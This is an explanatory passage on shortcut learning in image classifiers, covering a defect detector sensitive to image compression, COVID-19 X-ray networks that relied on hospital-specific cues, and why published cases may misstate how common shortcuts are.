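Keeping the inputs similar takes some care, however. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a detector of faulty products that scored each image by how much it differed from pictures of flawless ones. It missed 4% of the faulty items. When they switched to a better program for shrinking the images, the detector missed 26%. The old program had left a fine grain in the images that raised every item's score. The new one smoothed it away, so many faulty items no longer scored high enough to be flagged. Blurring the images before they reached the detector largely fixed the problem.

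Explicit rules also fail on cases their writers did not foresee. A program that counts holes misreads a 0 with a gap in it, and the hand-written models in Gillies and colleagues' ZIP-code reader rejected about one digit in ten. Doctors also miss cases of disease. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes a network that detected COVID-19 in X-rays better than human readers. It flagged 17 of 38 X-rays from infected patients that a radiologist had originally marked as normal. All its training X-rays came from emergency departments, which should remove some of the differences that misled the earlier networks. But we cannot tell from the score alone whether the network found faint signs of disease or some other cue, especially since most of the radiologists in the study saw no signs in those X-rays either.

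Broader training data can remove a particular shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues think that their network relied on the horses instead of the captions partly because it had trained first on ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset than PASCAL VOC. But *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding data does not necessarily help. A million more X-rays from the same two sources would have left the side markers just as predictive of COVID-19. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply X-rays of patients with and without the disease, so that signs of the hospital no longer reveal the diagnosis.

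### How common shortcuts are

Individual cases cannot show how often classifiers rely on shortcuts. Researchers tend to investigate systems they already suspect, and they are less likely to publish an investigation that finds nothing. DeGrave and colleagues chose networks whose training data made shortcuts very likely. But developers who never test their systems elsewhere have no failures to report. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

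Studies that test many systems in the same way are more informative. The surveys of 10 and 20 pathology models found that none was fully robust to differences between medical centres, but they did not count wrong diagnoses in clinics. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for specific shortcuts in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. The three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts.

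One of those three, BIMCV, had also supplied the COVID-19 X-rays for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish training set, and networks trained on that set learned shortcuts. This is probably because the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a different Spanish collection. If so, combining a well-curated collection with another can still produce a shortcut, and counting flawed collections would not show how often this happens.
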